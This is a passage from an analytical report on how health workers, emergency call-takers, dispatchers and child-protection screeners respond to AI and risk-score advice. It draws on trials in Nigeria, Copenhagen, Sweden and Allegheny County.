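| How much more often they rated the revised plan less harmful than the original | +25 points | −7 points |

All three differences in the reviewers' column are statistically significant, and none in the physicians' column is. The physicians' error rate is high partly because the researchers picked cases in which the physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The sample therefore cannot show how academic reviewers would have rated all the plans, but it does show that the two groups judged the same plans differently. Their agreement on whether a plan would cause short-term harm was barely better than chance (a kappa of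 0.03 to 0.06).

The researchers read the cases and found that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seemed to account for the disagreement. In their example of the model's feedback, a woman has a painful leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model's first recommendation was to measure her blood pressure again and treat it if it stayed high, before giving her a painkiller that could raise it further. An academic reviewer might credit the worker with preventing a future stroke, while the physician might know that the patient came about her leg, does not want daily tablets and is unlikely to return.

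Either judgement could be right. The academic reviewers had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the physicians had talked to the patients and may have had a better idea of which treatment they would keep taking. The researchers had told the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, so under those instructions it should not have given some of the advice that most impressed the reviewers.

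Reviewers of notes also cannot see what the worker failed to write down. Suppose a worker records a child's fever and cough but never checks for a stiff neck. If the model recommends a cough remedy and the worker adds it, the revised plan fits the notes better and may earn a higher rating, even though the child has untreated meningitis. A physician who examines the child can find the stiff neck. The academic reviewers in Kano were partly protected from this error because they could read the physician's notes, but many studies have only one set of notes per patient. In Kenya, reviewers of the notes rated plans written with AI Consult more highly, yet Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in patients' health.

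In Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, health workers in Nigeria answered patients' questions with and without ChatGPT-3.5, but had no patient to examine. Reviewers preferred the answers written with ChatGPT's help, according to the study's preprint. Such ratings can measure whether an answer is clearer or more accurate, but not whether the worker would have asked the patient the right questions.

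### Choosing a standard of correctness

Researchers can count over-reliance in a usability study only after someone has decided which advice was wrong. They already know this if they wrote the case and seeded the error themselves, but with real patients they need a standard to judge the advice against. Each standard used in Kano has a weakness.

The physicians had the best information about the patients, but their plans were not always right. In the plan they published before the trial, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that physicians "may also make medical errors". Academic reviewers noted serious errors by the physician for only two patients. Yet the physicians did not order a test for 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia. If the model had recommended a test for any of these 45, this would have counted as moving the worker's plan further from the physician's, even though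 the test would have found the anaemia.

Patients may also have told the physician and the worker different things. A worker could write a sensible plan for the symptoms she heard about and still disagree with a physician who heard about another symptom. This would add apparent errors to both of the worker's plans, but it should not favour one plan over the other.

Laboratory tests avoid differences of opinion, but they covered only three conditions. They also cannot show whether a patient who tests positive has a more urgent problem.

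If the standard used to label advice as good or bad is poor, workers will look worse at judging advice than they are. For example, if workers follow 50% of good advice and 20% of bad advice, but a random fifth of the advice under each label is mislabelled, they will appear to follow 44% of good advice and 26% of bad advice. The difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. In general, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels in each group.

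The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much wrong labels could have reduced the difference observed in Kano, which was about 4 points. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, the true difference would be about 8 points, which is still small. For it to be 30 points, about 43% of the labels would have to be wrong, which is close to labelling the advice by tossing a coin. Random mistakes by GPT-5 or the physicians are therefore unlikely to be hiding good judgement by the workers. Systematic mistakes could be, for example if workers correctly accepted a kind of test that the physicians rarely ordered.

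A usability study should therefore fix its standard before anyone sees the results, and match it to the purpose of the tool. The standard should give credit for finding high blood pressure in people who come about something else if the clinic wants the tool to do that, but not if it wants the tool to improve treatment of the problem that brought the patient in. A second clinician should examine a sample of patients soon after the worker does and rate their care plans, and reviewers who see only the notes should rate the same plans. If the clinician and the reviewers often disagree, the researchers should not rely on the notes alone. They should also report separately any advice that the experts disagree about, because a worker who rejects it has not clearly made a mistake.

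### Limits of the trial

For ethical reasons, the workers did not treat patients or share their diagnoses with them. They knew nobody would carry out their plans, so some may have taken less care than usual, while others may have taken more because a physician would read their work. They also faced no pressure from patients who wanted a particular drug.

Many of the cases were beyond the workers' usual scope. They said that outside the trial they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, and physicians considered about a quarter of the patients in the 491 visits seriously ill. Workers might judge advice better on the illnesses they normally treat. But they may have to treat patients like these when no physician is available, and advice could matter most then.

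In slides about the trial, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) say that the workers were better trained than average and that the trial took place outside the rainy malaria season. During that season, a worker who dropped malaria tests on the model's advice could miss many more cases.

The model is also old, and it gave one short reply without asking any questions. If 90% of a newer model's recommendations were helpful, a worker who followed a third of them at random would make mostly good changes. But she would still ignore two-thirds of the good advice and be as likely to follow a dangerous recommendation as a helpful one. In the World Bank's edition of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries. Their conclusion is fair for the tool they tested but may not hold for newer ones.

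In a later Nigerian trial involving real treatment, 100 community health extension workers in Kano and Oyo states can phone an AI system for spoken advice while they care for patients (PATH, *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*, 2025). The trial began recruiting in June 2025 and is due to cover about 3,000 patient visits. Medical experts read the transcripts the same day, and if the advice was unsafe, they call the worker and arrange to correct the patient's treatment. This protects patients and shows how often the advice is wrong given what the worker said. To find out what workers left out of their calls, the researchers would also need a clinician to examine some of the patients.

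## Emergency call-takers and child-protection screeners

Emergency call-takers and child-protection screeners cannot see the patient or child, so they have to rely on what a caller tells them. A call-taker has a minute or two to work out whether someone's heart has stopped. A screener has more time and can look up the family's records, but has to judge what may happen to a child in the coming months. Researchers have compared what staff in both jobs did with and without AI advice.

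### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

After a cardiac arrest, every minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of survival, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes, according to *To explain or not to explain?*. The call-taker has to recognise the arrest quickly and tell the caller how to do the compressions. In Copenhagen, the call-takers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training for the role.

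Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that monitors emergency calls and updates its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. If the estimate passes a threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the call-taker's main screen, but the call-taker can ignore it. From September 2018 to December 2019, the software randomly displayed or hid the alert each time the estimate passed the threshold. The researchers then used a national registry to identify which patients had had a cardiac arrest.

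| | Alert displayed (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Call-taker began instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Across all the calls it processed, the model recognised 85.0% of 1,110 confirmed arrests, while call-takers recognised 77.5%. Both figures are lower than those in the table because the table covers only arrests that the model flagged.

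The trial does not rule out a modest benefit from the alerts. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 2.6-percentage-point gain runs from −2 to +7. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, but call-takers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. The same call-takers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on the calls without them, which would have reduced the measured difference.

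### Why accurate alerts added so little

Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, and a correct alert improves recognition only if the call-taker would otherwise have missed the cardiac arrest. The software hid 2,661 alerts from call-takers. In the calls that the researchers analysed, only 32 of these alerts, or about one in 83, were for an arrest that the call-taker missed. Call-takers could easily have concluded from experience that the alerts were not useful, even though the model detected arrests better than they did.

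The alerts could also have saved time, but call-takers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. They seem to have kept questioning the caller until they were convinced themselves. This is understandable when more than four in five alerts are wrong, but it loses most of the time a correct alert could save.

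If call-takers had treated every alert as a cardiac arrest, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That would have increased total ambulances sent by 2.7%. A call-taker cannot weigh this trade-off during a call, so the ambulance service would have to decide whether the extra recognised arrests justify the extra ambulances and set a rule.

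### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since January 2021 and found only two randomised trials, including the one in Copenhagen. AI advice changed what staff did much more in the other trial than in the Copenhagen one.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how dispatchers at two Swedish centres chose between low-priority patients waiting for an ambulance. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score. Before choosing, dispatchers in both groups consulted the nurses who had assessed the patients.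 The researchers counted a choice as right if no other patient in the comparison turned out to have worse vital signs.

Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the marking and 62.5% without it, while random choice would have been correct in 55.7%. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). This is weak evidence of a benefit, because Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make the result non-significant.

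The marking had a much clearer effect on behaviour. Dispatchers chose the patient with the highest score in 80.9% of cases when they could see the marking and 54.0% when they could not. If they had always followed the tool's choice, they would have been right in 72.2% of cases. For every 100 times they chose differently from the tool, they made about 20 more mistakes than if they had followed it.

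The marking was red when the model was more confident and orange when it was less confident. Red markings would have been right in 78.5% of cases and orange ones in 67.4%, but dispatchers followed them almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). They seem to have ignored the color, which was a useful guide to when they should overrule the tool.

The Swedish dispatchers may have been more willing to follow advice because they had asked for it at the moment of decision. They also faced no equivalent of a false alarm, since all the patients were waiting for an ambulance. The dispatchers' own choices were only slightly better than chance, so they may have had no strong view to give up.

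Spangler and colleagues found no significant change in how often dispatchers followed the tool over nearly four years. But they estimated that the odds of dispatchers following it fell by 2% a month (95% confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 0.1% rise). A steady 2% fall would cut the odds by about 60% over 46 months, so the trial does not rule out alert fatigue or a gradual loss of trust.

### What emergency services use now

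Other research has mostly tested models without measuring how call-takers respond to them. In a Swedish evaluation that Lee and colleagues reviewed, a model recognised 86% of cardiac arrests and took a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. AAP's *ESOC 2023* reports that a Danish model found 63.0% of strokes in recorded calls, while call handlers had found 52.7%. The model's warnings were also right more often (24.9% versus 17.1%). The Copenhagen trial shows why such results do not establish that call handlers would find more strokes with the model's help.

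A later study of the Copenhagen model's errors found that the model often missed cardiac arrests when callers gave misleading descriptions, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language. Call-takers would probably struggle with these calls too, so the model may help them least with the hardest calls.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support widespread use, but some services already use AI. The Seattle Fire Department has used it on live medical calls since 2023, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). The department had not addressed a 2019 memo warning of possible bias related to accents, disabilities and race, and experts have called on it to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete. It did not tell the public about the AI for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public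 disclosure* (2026).

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 professionals surveyed thought centres should start by using it for routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. For most others, a call screener decides whether to send someone to investigate ("screen in" the report) or to screen it out. Since August 2016, screeners have had a risk score to help them.

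*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the tool. It used hundreds of items from public records about the children and adults connected with a report, including earlier contact with child welfare services, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model estimated each child's chance of being removed from home, and a second estimated the chance of a further report about the child. The tool converted both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and showed only the highest score for any child in the family. A screener who saw a 19 could not tell whether it meant a high risk of removal or of a further report.

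If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. This made screening in the default, and staff screened in 61% of labelled reports between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

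Allegheny County introduced a second version of its screening tool in December 2018, according to its Department of Human Services (2019). It was still using the tool in April 2024, when the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) described two defaults. Under the high-risk protocol, the default is to screen in. Under the low-risk protocol, the default is to screen out if the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven years old. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do so.

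### When the tool displayed wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had turned some of the tool's inputs into zeros. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

The tool had clearly influenced screeners. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but the choice of reports changed. Among those whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share that screeners investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They did not follow the wrong scores blindly, though:

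| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label that the correct score did not justify | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Screeners were best at catching scores that were too low. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw. They were less successful with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They still investigated 57% of the reports that were wrongly given this label. The label may therefore have led to some unnecessary investigations, although these families may also have had above-average risks.

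The error was relatively easy to check because the screeners could look at the original records, which still contained the correct values, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. They also point out that the tool displayed no inputs or explanation. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged screeners from opening the records.

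These results are less informative about errors that the model makes with correct data. In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have displayed, whether or not the child was in danger. The investigations provide a partial check. When screeners investigated a report with a score of 11 to 15, the county accepted the family for services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, and in 15% of the others. There is no such check for reports that screeners did not investigate.

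A later study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and did not account for context, and they rarely changed their minds. These objections may often be correct, but workers who can raise them against any score they disagree with will also reject some good advice.

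### Who finds out about a mistake

An ambulance crew discovers a missed cardiac arrest within minutes, but the call-taker learns of it only if someone tells them. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* reports that SOS Alarm, which handles emergency calls in Sweden, did not continuously review its cardiac arrest calls. It also cites research by Hardeland and colleagues in which education, simulated calls and feedback together raised recognition of cardiac arrests from 89% to 95%, while delayed recognition fell from 21% to 6%. The gain in recognition is larger than what the alerts achieved in Copenhagen, but the two studies are not directly comparable and it is unclear how much feedback contributed.

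Feedback could also teach call-takers how far to trust the alerts, but only if it includes what the tool advised. Call-takers who hear only about false alarms will learn to ignore the tool. They also need to hear about cardiac arrests that the tool flagged and they missed. These cases are so rare that the service would have to collect them from all call-takers' calls.

Child-protection screeners get feedback mainly about the reports they screen in. After the tool's launch, 56% of investigations in Allegheny ended with the family neither accepted for services nor already having an open case. If a screener wrongly screens out a report, nobody visits the family, and the mistake may be discovered only through another report or a tragedy. KDKA's *Allegheny Co.'s New High-Tech Tool Helping To Protect Children* describes a case from before the tool in which neighbours repeatedly called the county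 about two young brothers. Caseworkers never checked, and the boys died in a fire while home alone.

This one-sided feedback can make a low score seem safer than it is. Suppose a screener screens out 200 low-scoring reports, ten of which concern children in danger. If only two of those ten come to light, the scores will appear to have been wrong 1% of the time instead of 5%.

High scores are also hard to judge from outcomes, because the county can remove a child only after it has investigated. If the county investigates more families with high scores, it will find more reasons to remove their children, and the scores will look more accurate. By contrast, a call-taker's decision doesn't affect whether the patient was already in cardiac arrest. A county could partly correct for this bias in child-protection outcomes by following screened-out children through later reports and hospital records,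 then telling screeners what it found.

### Rules for departing from the advice

Staff responded very differently to the three tools:

| | Cardiac arrest alert | Marking for the next ambulance | Mandatory screen-in label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff made the tool's choice without its advice | 90.5% | 54.0% | 58% |
| With its advice | 93.1% | 80.9% | 71% |
| What staff had to do to depart from it | Ignore the alert | Choose another patient | Get a supervisor's approval |

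The first column covers only alerts that were right. The last column compares periods before and after the launch, and the technical fault left some of the later reports without the label. The largest change came from the Swedish tool, which dispatchers could freely overrule, so advice can have an effect without a strict rule. In Allegheny, screeners also investigated fewer reports with low and moderate scores, although no approval rule applied to those reports.

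Researchers could estimate the effect of the label and the approval rule in Allegheny by comparing reports whose highest removal score was 17 with those whose highest was 18. The families' risks should be almost the same, but screeners needed approval only for the second group. A jump in investigations between the two scores would therefore be due mainly to the label and the rule.

An approval rule can protect children if the supervisor reviews the report properly, but it also makes following the default easier than overriding it, even when the score is wrong. The low-risk default may be more dangerous than the high-risk one because it encourages screeners to dismiss reports that need investigation, and those are the mistakes they are least likely to hear about.

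Fear of blame could have a similar effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, presumably because people check more carefully when they may have to defend a decision. But that may depend on which decisions they have to defend. A screener who wrongly overrules a high score leaves a record of the override, while one who follows it and sends an investigator to a safe family may never have to explain why. If so, the screener's safest course is to follow the score, even when she has good reason to doubt it.

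The same could happen with emergency calls. The Copenhagen software recorded every alert that call-takers ignored. If managers looked at this record only after a missed cardiac arrest, call-takers might start sending an ambulance for every alert, and better screen design would not change that. Neither Blomberg and colleagues nor De-Arteaga and colleagues measured fear of blame, so its effect in these two services is unknown.

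A usability test that leaves out the approval step and the record of overrides may misrepresent how staff will act at work. Testers could deliberately reproduce the fault in Allegheny's tool by setting one of its inputs to zero and leaving the correct value in the family's record. All the screeners would see the same screen, but only half would need a supervisor's approval to depart from the score. If that half followed more of the wrong scores, the approval rule would be the likely cause.
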